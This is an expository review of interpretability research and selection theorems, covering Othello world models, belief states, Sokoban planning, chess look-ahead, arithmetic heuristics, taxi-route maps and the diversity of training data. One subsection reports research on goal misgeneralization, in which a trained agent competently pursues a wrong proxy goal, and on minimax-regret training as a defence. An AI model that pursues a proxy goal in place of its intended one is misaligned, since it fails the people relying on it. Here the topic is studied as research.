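
### Twins without loops

He and colleagues prove that some differences between networks can't show up in behaviour. A recurrent network has loops that let a unit's activity influence its own later activity, while a feed-forward network has none. For every recurrent network and any chosen number of time steps, there is a feed-forward network that produces the same outputs, with the same probabilities, after that many steps. The basic idea is to unroll the loop, so that a loop that runs ten times becomes ten layers that run once each.

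Unrolled networks are a harder problem for selection theorems than lookup tables, which a modest size limit excludes. An unrolled network needs only one more copy of its units for each step, so it might easily fit within the same limit. Testing over longer periods would eventually expose it, but a theorem about a fixed period can't establish whether a network has a loop.

Recording internal units can distinguish twins whose inputs and outputs match. He and colleagues measure the average evidence per trial, which they call the information distance, D. Establishing a claim with an error probability of at most α takes at least ln(1/α)/D trials on average. For one pair of twins with four units each, recording only inputs and outputs gives D = 0, so no number of trials is enough. Recording one internal unit gives D ≈ 0.18, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 17 trials (ln 20 / 0.18). With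 all four units recorded, it takes about four.

Those low numbers apply when researchers have narrowed the possibilities to two known networks. In one of the paper's examples, establishing a claim about a four-unit network without knowing the alternatives took about 39,000 trials. When one of the four units was not recorded, networks that differed greatly in how strongly their parts interact produced identical data. In a similar case with two hidden units, the researchers could tell such networks apart only by setting the activity of a hidden unit.

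### What performance can still determine

The card-shuffling task gives the clearest indication of which structure a theorem could predict. Jeong and colleagues prove that if a network's representation of a shuffle records only whether it is even or odd, the network can't get more than one answer in 60 right, however many layers it has and however long it trains. Sixty different shuffles have the same representation, so the later layers can't distinguish them. The researchers trained networks under 163 restrictions of this general kind, and the networks' accuracy came within 3% of the calculated limit on average.

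This works as a selection theorem that tolerates a lot of error. A network that gets only 5% of the answers right must still record more about a shuffle than whether it is even or odd. Like Nayebi's memory theorem, it determines which distinctions a network must keep, whatever algorithm the network uses.

Jeong and colleagues also predicted the form in which networks would keep these distinctions. Relabelling the shuffles in certain ways leaves the task unchanged. The researchers prove that only a short list of representations respects this symmetry, and that two of these tie for the smallest that can distinguish every shuffle, each taking up 16 of the 120 available dimensions. In 20 ordinary training runs, the median share of the network's representation in one of these two was 90.5%, compared with 13.3% at random. It was the same one of the two in every run.

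Good performance doesn't require this outcome, since eight of the 20 networks generalized fully with only 33% to 58% of their representation in the predicted form. Jeong and colleagues point out that the task is symmetric but gradient descent doesn't have to preserve that symmetry. Which of the two tied forms prevails also depends on the starting parameters. Raising the rival form's initial share to 18%, from the random level of about 13%, made it prevail in all ten runs.

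Researchers could therefore use a theorem about performance to work out which distinctions to look for in a network. To predict how the network represents them, they would also need assumptions about symmetry and inductive bias, which held only approximately in the 20 runs. A particular network's architecture and starting parameters mostly determine which circles, units or connections it uses, and researchers have to examine the network to identify them.

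## Looking inside networks for the structures the theorems predict

A theorem determined which distinctions networks must keep to combine card shuffles, and researchers then looked inside such networks to see how they kept them. Researchers have also searched networks that play games, predict sequences, do arithmetic or give directions. Some found structures that selection theorems lead one to expect, such as a plan or a record of a game board, while others found collections of narrow rules or no sign of the expected structure. A missing structure counts against a theorem only if the network performed as well, and on as wide a range of tasks, as the theorem assumes.

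### Reading a variable and changing it

Researchers look for these structures mainly with probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier or formula trained to read a variable, such as the contents of a square on a game board, from a network's internal activity. An intervention then alters that activity to test whether the network uses the variable.

The best-known example uses Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, with no mention of a board or colours. On new games, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. It can't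 have memorized the games, because a second network, trained without any games that began with one particular move of the four possible openings, predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. The best one misclassified 1.7% of squares, while similar probes on an untrained network misclassified at least 25%. The comparison matters because the moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could work out the board itself from any activity that preserves the list of moves.

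Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activity, did much worse, with error rates above 20%. This suggested that the network represented the board in a more complicated way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, so its label for a black disc changes with every move. Converting "mine" to "black" requires combining the label with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. Linear probes trained on "mine" and "opponent's" instead of "black" and "white" classified 99.6% of squares correctly. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks some information, since the researcher may have looked for it in the wrong form.

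An accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activity until the probe read a board with one disc changed, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game could reach. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result (0.10 errors) simply by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the network's activity.

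These experiments rule out anything like the lookup table of the sticky-door robot, where changing one row changes only one answer. But no theorem about performance required the network to keep a record of the board. A transformer can reread all the earlier moves at every step, so the list of moves would satisfy the memory theorems. The record of the board seems to come from the way gradient descent solves the task. It also appears in other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and used an unsupervised method to recover the board with up to 99% accuracy. The models had learned very similar board features.

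### A board made of many rules

The Othello network's board representation does not explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often arrived at the correct legal moves before the layer where a probe could first read the whole board. As the board fills up, most empty squares become legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet interventions on the board representation still worked late in the game, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11 per position. The network apparently has more than one way to find legal moves and combines them.

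A 2024 post by jylin, Adam Karvonen and others, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, reanalysed the network in more detail. According to *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), the post showed that the network predicts legal moves using many heuristics. In a made-up example, one unit might respond when a player has just moved to a corner and the neighbouring disc belongs to the opponent. Such a network learns many special cases instead of the single rule for trapping discs that a person would write and apply to every square and direction.

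This is compatible with the interventions. If hundreds of local rules together compute the state of the board, and the network's predictions depend on the result, then the network still has a record of the board. The reanalysis does undermine the stronger idea that the network has learned the rules of Othello in a general form, but no selection theorem predicts that. The board has only 64 squares, and as Nikankin and colleagues point out, heuristics can be enough to predict legal moves reliably in a board game. A general rule would have a clear advantage only if the network had to play on larger and larger boards.

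### Beliefs about a hidden state

Many theorems concern agents that have to infer something hidden, whereas Othello players can see the whole board. Suppose a machine prints 0, then 1, then 0 or 1 at random, and repeats these three steps forever. An observer who doesn't know which step comes first should give each a probability of one third, which makes the first symbol equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the machine prints 0 and then 1, the observer can be certain that the random step comes next. The next symbol is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the observer now knows that the one after it will be 0.

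The observer's probabilities for the three steps are called a belief state. Write them as a row of numbers η, and let T(x) be the table of probabilities that the machine prints x and moves from each step to each other step. After seeing x, the observer's new belief is

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The belief state determines the probabilities of all future symbols, and hence the predictive state.

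Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states in small transformers they had trained only to predict the next symbol. In one experiment, the symbols came from a process with three hidden states. Each possible belief about the current state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty, and the beliefs that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. Using linear regression, the researchers found a plane in the network's 64-dimensional activity on which the activity formed almost the same fractal.

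A regression on 64 dimensions might fit almost any shape. To test for this, Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs so that each input had the wrong one, and the fitted points collapsed into the centre of the triangle. They also fitted the regression on 20% of the data, and the fractal still appeared in the other 80%. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the closer a network's predictions came to the theoretical optimum, the more accurately its activity represented the beliefs. An error-tolerant selection theorem would predict this relationship, but Shai and colleagues leave the effect of imperfect performance for future work.

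A second process had 36 distinct belief states, many of which implied the same probabilities for the next symbol. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched the distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). So the network kept distinctions that mattered only for later predictions. The full pattern appeared only in all the layers taken together.

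This study comes closest of those discussed here to meeting the theorems' premises, because the networks were nearly optimal, the state was hidden, and the researchers could check all possible inputs. Earlier work had proved that a recurrent network that predicts the next symbol as well as possible must carry all the information from the past that bears on the future. Shai and colleagues say this is much less obvious for transformers, which can reread their input. Good performance also doesn't require the linear form they found, since a transformer built by hand solves the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The linear form must therefore come from training.

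The experiments covered only processes with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Shai and colleagues also didn't intervene on the beliefs, so they showed that the information is present but not how the networks use it.

### Plans

Agent-like structure includes a planner as well as a world model. The best evidence for a learned planner comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent trained by reinforcement learning with no built-in world model or search procedure. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions.

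For each square, they trained a linear probe to predict whether the agent would step onto that square again, and from which direction. Another probe predicted whether the agent would next push a box off the square, and in which direction. Both did far better than probes given only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate as it waited. During training, the agent began to benefit from such pauses around the time readable plans appeared.

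Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the activity for the squares on the short route to mean "never", and the activity at the start of the long route to mean that the agent would go that way. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took the long route 98.8% of the time and pushed a box the long way 80.6% of the time. Random changes of the same size produced these results 27.8% and 4.1% of the time. In the first layer, the box intervention worked only 56.2% of the time, against 31.5% for random changes.

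This is strong evidence that the plans guide the agent. The evidence that the agent evaluates plans is weaker and comes mainly from examples in which it appears to try a route, find it blocked and switch to another. The probes also reveal less about the world model than about the planner, because they decode what the agent was going to do, not what would happen if it did something else.

The theorems on recovering a world model from a policy don't predict any of this, because they apply only to agents that accept many different goals, and this one has only one. But Sokoban severely punishes short-sighted moves, and the agent's architecture suits planning, with a separate piece of memory for each square and several rounds of computation per move. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different architecture and in a version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent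 would learn to plan in a generic environment.

The chess program Leela uses a network that was not trained for research. Leela normally searches through possible continuations, but Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined only the network, which suggests moves from a single position. They used 22,500 puzzles that this network could solve and a weaker one couldn't. For each puzzle, they slightly altered the position, copied the network's activity for one square from its run on the altered position into its run on the original, and measured how much this lowered the odds of the correct move.

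One of the most important squares was where the player's next piece would land after the opponent had replied. Copying the activity for that square reduced the odds of the correct move by an amount equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Other squares typically mattered much less, except those directly affected by the alteration or the first move. A probe could predict that future move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network. About 1.5 million numbers control the flow of information between squares, and in over 10% of puzzles, deleting one of them was enough to reduce a 50% chance of the correct move to 18% or less.

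The puzzles were unusually hard, and the effects were strongest in the many that began with a sacrifice. Jenner and colleagues therefore don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the same network can process alternative lines of play and positions up to seven moves ahead, but this varies greatly with the position. The network may sometimes look ahead without using the result to choose its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", concludes that learned priors can override look-ahead.

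Training put unusual pressure on Leela's network to look ahead, because it was trained to imitate the results of searches by an earlier version. The network is therefore a poor test of whether good performance alone leads to planning, but it does show that gradient descent can compress some of what a search achieves into a single pass through a network.

### Arithmetic by many approximate rules

Small networks trained only on clock arithmetic learn an algorithm that covers every case. Nikankin and colleagues found that language models, which learn from ordinary text, do arithmetic quite differently. They tested four models, including two versions of Llama 3, on problems such as 226 − 68, in which the models treat each number as a single token.

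The researchers copied activity between problems to locate a circuit that accounted for 96% of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3's performance on these problems. In its later layers, about 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce the correct answers. Most of these units responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. For example, one raised the scores of all answers between 150 and 180 when the result of a subtraction fell in that range, and others responded when the first number was even. When the answer was 158, no single unit determined it, but more units supported 158 than any other answer.

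Of the most important units, 91% could be matched to a pattern of this kind. Switching off all the units for one pattern reduced accuracy on problems that fit the pattern from 95% to an average of 66%. Units for other patterns made up for some of the loss. In another model, Pythia, the same kind of mechanism already produced most correct answers at the earliest stage when the model could do arithmetic, so it hadn't replaced an earlier method.

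Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor simple memorization. The distinction between heuristics and algorithms may be less sharp than this suggests. In McCracken and colleagues' account of clock arithmetic, each unit also supports a range of answers, and the correct answer is where the ranges overlap. But those ranges follow a common scheme that leaves no gaps. In Llama 3, some units fail to respond to problems that fit their pattern, and the model gets some sums wrong.

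This is not a counterexample to a selection theorem, because the models were imperfect and the range of problems was small. Only about half a million pairs of whole numbers add up to 1,000 or less. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model could store all those answers thousands of times over, so even a lookup table would fit. The way the models split up numbers may also have prevented them from learning the method taught in schools, which works on one digit at a time. Nikankin and colleagues expect that models that read single digits might give different results.

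### A street map behind the wrong turns

For two years, the most striking evidence that a network can perform well with an incoherent world model came from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The paper trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets in the paper's data. Each route listed a starting point, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "southwest". One network learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes under varying traffic, and one from random walks. Nearly all the turns the networks predicted were legal.

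Vafa and colleagues argue that this is a weak test. They imagine a version of Connect Four with 7 columns, each able to hold 1,000 discs. Columns are rarely full, so a program that picks one at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions, even though the program contains no information about the board. A better test considers longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are possible after both. The network trained on random walks scored 0.50 out of 1 on this test, and the other two scored 0.10 or less.

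The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Random errors alone don't explain this, since correct routes with errors added at the same rate produced a much more accurate map.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a good map inside the random-walk network. They could read the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They then altered the activity that represented the taxi's position. In a sample of 200 cases, the network chose the correct next move from the false position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection. To test whether the network represented streets, they inserted an intersection, gave the network a move, and checked which intersections became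 more active. The correct one ranked first for 77% of streets and in the top five for 93%.

The network also has a "compass", separate from its map, that represents the direction of the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed it, the network still made legal turns but could rarely reach distant destinations, so the map alone isn't enough for navigation. Probing only for the map would not have found the compass.

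The network makes wrong turns when it loses track of which intersection it is at. It represents thousands of intersections as directions in a layer with only 1,600 dimensions, so the directions must overlap, which is called superposition. If the signal for the true intersection weakens, the signal for a similar one can exceed it. Most of these errors don't cause a wrong turn, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. But the signal for the true intersection weakens most when a ride has already lasted at least 60 moves and the destination is still at least 20 moves away. These situations made up 0.1% of the training data and 5.4% of the rides used to draw the incoherent map.

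Vafa and colleagues' test of continuations was sensitive to the same problem. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that led to the same intersection. The network represented the correct intersection for both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, but it went wrong during the continuation. When they kept boosting the correct position, the network's score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

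The networks trained on shortest routes are different. The table combines results from both studies. The second-to-last column shows the share of intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could read with at least 90% accuracy. The last column shows how often a probe could predict the next intersection from the current activity and a move.

| Training routes | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with 1% random detours | Intersections readable | Next intersection predicted |
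|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Shortest, varying traffic | 96% | 52% | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 99.6% | 89.2% |

Vafa and colleagues' own probe identified the current intersection in 91% of examples for the first network. The two results needn't conflict, because a probe can be right about most examples but unreliable for most intersections if some intersections appear much more often than others. The probing methods also differed.

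The two shortest-route networks became unreliable when a detour replaced one turn in a hundred, so they lacked the competence that the theorems assume. Their weak maps are what one would expect from the theorems, but don't prove the theorems right. The random-walk network had a good map and coped with most detours. It still produced valid routes 74% of the time when random turns replaced three quarters of its own choices.

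The random-walk network also shows that an observer can recover a bad map from a network that contains a good one. The theorems on recovering a model from a policy guarantee accuracy only if the agent's failure rate stays within a limit, and this network fails more often on long routes. A smaller network trained on random walks got lost about a third as often as the larger one, though its internal map was no better on most measures. So differences in performance between two networks don't always reflect differences in their world models.

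Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast between Li and colleagues' two Othello networks. When the researchers forced moves on them, the network trained on random games still played almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. They also tested language models on puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike. That score now seems more ambiguous evidence of an incoherent world model than it did before the taxi network was reanalyzed, because a network can also score low by failing to use a coherent one.

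### Orbits without forces

A later study by Vafa and others, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), tested whether a network that predicts planets' movements has learned Newton's law of gravity. The test, called an inductive bias probe, gives the network a small amount of new information and checks how it extrapolates, without examining its activity directly. If the network's world model is Newtonian, its extrapolations should follow Newton's law.

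The network predicted trajectories very accurately but showed no such tendency. When the researchers fitted a formula to its predictions of the force on a planet, they got a nonsensical law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that even a transformer the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens failed this way, and that the cause remained unclear.

Predicting an orbit doesn't require the concept of force. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a network that works out the ellipse can predict where the planet will be. The orbit also doesn't determine the force on the planet, because a planet much lighter than its star follows the same path whatever its mass, while the gravitational force on it is proportional to its mass. A theorem that assumes only accurate predictions of orbits can therefore guarantee that a network contains information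 about the orbit, but not that it represents the force.

Richens and Everitt's theorem about causal models assumes that an agent copes with changes to its environment, such as a doubling of the star's mass or a push to the planet. Accurate predictions of undisturbed orbits don't establish that ability, so the absence of the law doesn't contradict the theorem.

The result still weakens the hope that accurate prediction will lead a network to the underlying laws. The planet's acceleration at each point follows from its path, so the network had enough information to find at least how gravity weakens with distance. The failure also matters in practice, because models that did better on inductive bias probes adapted better to new tasks that relied on the same world model.

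## Does training data supply the variety the theorems assume?

Undisturbed orbits are one example of training data without the variety that the theorems assume. Each theorem asks for a different kind of variety:

- Richens and Everitt's causal theorem requires good decisions after every change to any variable that affects the outcome.
- The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues requires success on counting goals for every transition. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 25 attempts per goal, that makes 50,000 goals of depth 51.
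- Nayebi's memory theorem, in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, is informative only if the evaluation often includes tests that call for opposite confident bets after different histories.

Developers train language models mostly on predicting the next token of text. They then apply reinforcement learning to selected tasks, often ones where a program can check the answer. They don't choose the text or the tasks to meet the theorems' assumptions about variety.

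### Why rare situations escape

Suppose the robot that recognises sticky doors only by their red paint scores one point for each door it handles correctly, and one door in 1,000 has the wrong colour. Even if it fails on every miscoloured door, it averages 0.999, which is 0.001 less than a robot that handles every door correctly. A network's other errors can easily make such a small gap hard to detect. To measure a success rate of 97% to within 0.1 percentage points, an engineer needs more than 100,000 test situations.

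The theorems about average regret can't rule out such failures either, unless regret is extremely low. If merging histories matters in only 1 in 1,000 draws, the memory theorem guarantees only that an agent that merges them has an average regret of at least about 0.03% at a margin of 0.25, so it rules out merging only for agents with regret below that.

Training may still correct the fault. If each step uses 256 doors, 500,000 steps include about 128,000 miscoloured doors, even though about 77% of steps include none.

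Next-token prediction also penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than a score between 0 and 1 does. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. If p is one in a million in 0.1% of situations, those situations add 0.014 to the average loss. But a network can avoid most of this penalty by hedging, since with p = ½ the same situations add only 0.0007.

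### Training against the worst case

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when two goals call for different behavior only in rare situations. In one of the paper's games, a simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. If the cheese is almost always in the top left corner during training, a mouse that goes to the corner does nearly as well as one that looks for the cheese. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal, such as reaching the corner.

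Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, a share α of training mazes separates the two goals, and training finds some policy whose average score is within ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is no larger than ε, at least one such policy pursues the wrong goal perfectly. If a share β of mazes separates the goals after training, and pursuing the wrong goal can lower the score by more than C in each of them, this policy's average score is then more than βC below the best. With α = 0.001, β = 1 and C = 0.5, the mouse's average score is at most 0.001 below the best in training and more than 0.5 below it afterwards. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that gradient descent will find it.

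Minimax regret training replaces the fixed set of mazes with an adversary that looks for mazes where the agent's regret is highest. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can move the cheese away from the corner until ignoring it causes high regret. The mouse sees the whole maze, so a perfect policy has zero regret in every maze. A policy within ε of the minimax optimum therefore has an expected regret of at most ε in every maze, however rare. This is close to the worst-case premise of the 2024 and 2025 theorems, although it covers mazes rather than changes to every variable or counting goals.

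In the experiments, the share of separating levels ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The researchers also used a game where the cheese usually lay on a dish, and one where the mouse collected keys to open chests. In the corner and chest games, ordinary training on randomly sampled levels led to the wrong goal until about 1 in 10 levels were separating. In the dish game, 1 in 100 was enough to prevent this. So training can produce the wrong goal even when separating situations are much more common than 1 in 1,000.

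The regret-based methods kept a collection of levels where the agent seemed to have high regret and trained the agent on them. All of them worked in the corner game at 1%. The most flexible method also edited levels to make new ones. When it was given the best possible score for each level, it was robust in all three games at every positive share tested.

When the best possible score is unknown, the method has to estimate it, for example from the agent's best result so far on the level. Suppose a mouse could open three chests but has only opened one. Its best and recent scores are both 1, so its estimated regret is zero although its true regret is 2. In the chest game, the flexible method did worse than random sampling when it relied on such estimates.

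If no training level separated the goals, even the flexible method needed edits that could create a level that did. It also needs a reward that is reliable in unusual situations. These conditions are easy to meet in a maze, but much harder to meet for a language model whose tasks involve the real world. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) discusses regret-based design as a way to construct training environments for language models that reason at length. PAIRED, an early regret-based method, estimates regret by comparing the agent's score with a second agent's, so it would miss a failure that both agents share.

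### How many tasks are enough

Training might also produce a general solution if it includes enough different tasks, without an adversary to choose them. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested this with transformers that had to learn a rule from examples in the prompt. Each rule multiplied each of eight input numbers by its own hidden weight, then added the results and some random noise. After seeing up to 15 input-output examples, the network had to predict the output for a new input.

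The training rules came from a fixed list. A network could memorize the list and work out which rules on it best matched the examples, or it could estimate the weights directly with ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any rule of this kind. Raventós and colleagues compared the networks' predictions with the exact predictions of both strategies.

With up to about 64 rules, the networks predicted almost exactly as the memorizing strategy would. With more rules, they moved towards ridge regression, the general method. Training on more examples of the same rules pushed the networks towards memorizing when the number of rules was below a certain threshold, and towards ridge regression when it was above.

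| Network | Layers | Width | Threshold number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 | 64 | 2,048 to 4,096 |
| Base | 8 | 128 | 16,384 to 32,768 |

The threshold grew moderately with task difficulty, to about 32,768 rules for 16 inputs and 65,536 for 32. This is much slower than the exponential growth in the number of possible rules. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) also finds a transition in a simplified transformer, and measures diversity as the number of tasks divided by the number of inputs.

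The general method had a higher training loss than the memorizing strategy, because the training rules all came from the list. A theorem about optimal performance on the training distribution would therefore have wrongly predicted memorization, while one that assumed competence on all rules would have correctly predicted the general method, even though training included only a tiny fraction of those rules. This is encouraging for selection theorems, though the new rules came from the same distribution as the training rules. The experiment also compared only the networks' predictions, so it doesn't establish how the networks computed them.

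### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the choice between the two strategies as a trade-off. They model a network's predictions as a weighted average of the two strategies' predictions. After N training steps on D tasks, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorizing is

γN^(1−a) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D).

ΔL is the amount by which memorizing lowers the average training loss, and ΔK is the penalty for its greater complexity. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs. The memorizing strategy needs the whole list of tasks, so its penalty grows with D. Early in training, the penalty dominates and the network generalizes. As evidence accumulates, the first term can exceed the penalty, and the network starts to memorize.

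The two terms are equal when

N = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−a)).

If a were ½, doubling the ratio of the penalty to the loss advantage would quadruple the training time before memorization took over. With more tasks, the penalty rises and the advantage usually falls, so the general solution lasts much longer.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, classification, and predicting which balls come out of an urn. In each setting, they fitted only three numbers (a, γ and an exponent in the complexity penalty) to the networks' predictions. Across many versions of the setup, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variation in the regression networks' predictions, and it did nearly as well in the other two settings.

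The two research groups disagree about very long training. Raventós and colleagues found that above the threshold, networks kept moving towards the general method, and extending the small network's training to 2 million steps didn't change the threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorization in the urn task even when there were many tasks. Both results could be right if the crossover to memorization in regression comes after 2 million steps. Diversity would then delay memorization rather than prevent it, though the delay could be longer than any realistic training run.

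Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, propose a different cause. In their small transformer, the outcome depends on the learning speeds of the parts that memorize and the parts that generalize. All three studies agree that diversity helps determine which solution wins, but none gives a threshold for language models. Raventós and colleagues point out that it isn't even clear how to divide ordinary text into tasks.

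### What text can teach about interventions

The causal theorem assumes competence after interventions, so a large number of similar tasks isn't enough. A common objection is that language models can't acquire this competence just by reading text. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) calls the difference between seeing and doing a fundamental barrier for them. For example, a record showing that ice cream sales and drownings rise together can't establish whether banning ice cream would prevent any drownings.

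But text also contains descriptions of experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues argue that an experiment's results still come from an intervention, even for someone who only reads the report. A system could learn how to experiment from such reports, then investigate new situations itself.

They tested this with an agent that learned only by imitating recorded actions. Each record involved five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links. An expert set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then chose the best intervention to raise a target variable. D never influenced E in the training records, even indirectly, but had the strongest influence on E in the tests. The agent discovered this link through its own experiments, used it, and earned nearly the best possible reward. Its choices matched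 the optimal strategy more closely than they matched any of four simpler rules, two of which relied on correlations.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only on next-token prediction. The model had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. Its prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of these properties mattered. It could use the same experimental method when the third property mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

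Richens and Everitt assume a different kind of competence. Their agent knows what has changed and must decide well immediately, while the imitating agent had to experiment first. Training had given the imitating agent a method for building a causal model, but before those experiments it had no model of the new system that an observer could recover. The method worked under favourable conditions, with few variables, no causal loops and the freedom to set any variable directly.

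Text can also supply causal knowledge without new experiments. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) cites work in which GPT-4 identified which of two variables causes the other far more often than chance, and attributes this result to scientific writing by people who understood the causes they described. Even *Why We Need World Models for AGI* accepts that a purpose-built world model can learn spurious correlations if its data contain no interventions. The quality of the interventional data therefore seems to matter more than whether the system is a language model.

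### Wider reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning lets a model intervene for itself, but only in the environments its developers provide. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between adding experience in the same environment, tasks under the same rules, and environments with different rules. More tasks under fixed rules bring training closer to the premises of the 2025 theorem about goals, but the causal theorem requires the rules to change. According to the paper, developers typically train language agents in a narrow set of fixed environments, and performance often collapses when the rules change.

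Training a model in a single environment can improve or worsen its performance in others. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), training a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching raised its score on a simulated shopping site by 18.48 points. Training the same kind of model on BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, lowered its shopping score from 28.59 to 10.25. Performance improved in most transfers to new environments but remained well below performance in the training environment.

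Training in more environments seems to help. *EnvFactory* (2026) trained models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to use software tools in 50, 75 or 85 environments. Each increase improved performance on a separate test of tool use. The second improvement was smaller, perhaps because later environments overlapped with earlier ones, but some slowdown is expected because the second increase added only 10 environments and the first added 25.

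The kind of variety also matters. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data and Curricula* (2026) found that training an 8-billion-parameter model on 20,000 artificial problems from four environments improved its mathematics more than training it on 25,000 real programming problems. A survey, *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), reports strong transfer between mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining text, but very little for abstract logic. Some apparent generalization from reinforcement learning may therefore depend on variety already in the pretraining text.

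Developers are building larger collections of environments, such as the 400 in *RLVE* (2025). *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) combines environments from a pool of 300 into composite tasks. Such tasks could bring training closer to the deep goals of the 2025 theorem, but a long chain of different problems doesn't test how often one particular transition occurs.

### Which premises training meets

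Next-token prediction comes closest to meeting the premise of Nayebi's theorem on recovering probabilities, which requires bets at many thresholds. For a question with two possible answers, minimising −ln p is equivalent to doing well on bets at every threshold between 0 and 1, with extra weight on the extremes. A network with a nearly optimal loss must therefore assign accurate probabilities to most continuations that are common in its text. Reinforcement learning usually rewards success alone, which reveals much less about the probabilities behind a choice.

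| Premise | Next-token prediction | Reinforcement learning on selected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Bets at many thresholds | Largely met for common text | Mostly missed |
| Frequent tests that separate histories | Met for common distinctions | Depends on the choice of tasks |
| Success on deep goals for every transition | Missed | Long tasks meet the depth but not the coverage |
| Competence after every intervention | Reports of experiments help, but coverage is incomplete | Missed where the rules stay fixed |
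| Low regret in the worst case | Missed | Approached only in small environments with a strong adversary |

The theorems about average regret are therefore the most likely to apply to large language models, as long as their conclusions concern distinctions that often matter. The causal theorem is the least likely to apply, since no training set covers every intervention. A good average score can't show that a network handles rare situations, so engineers would have to find the relevant cases and test them separately.

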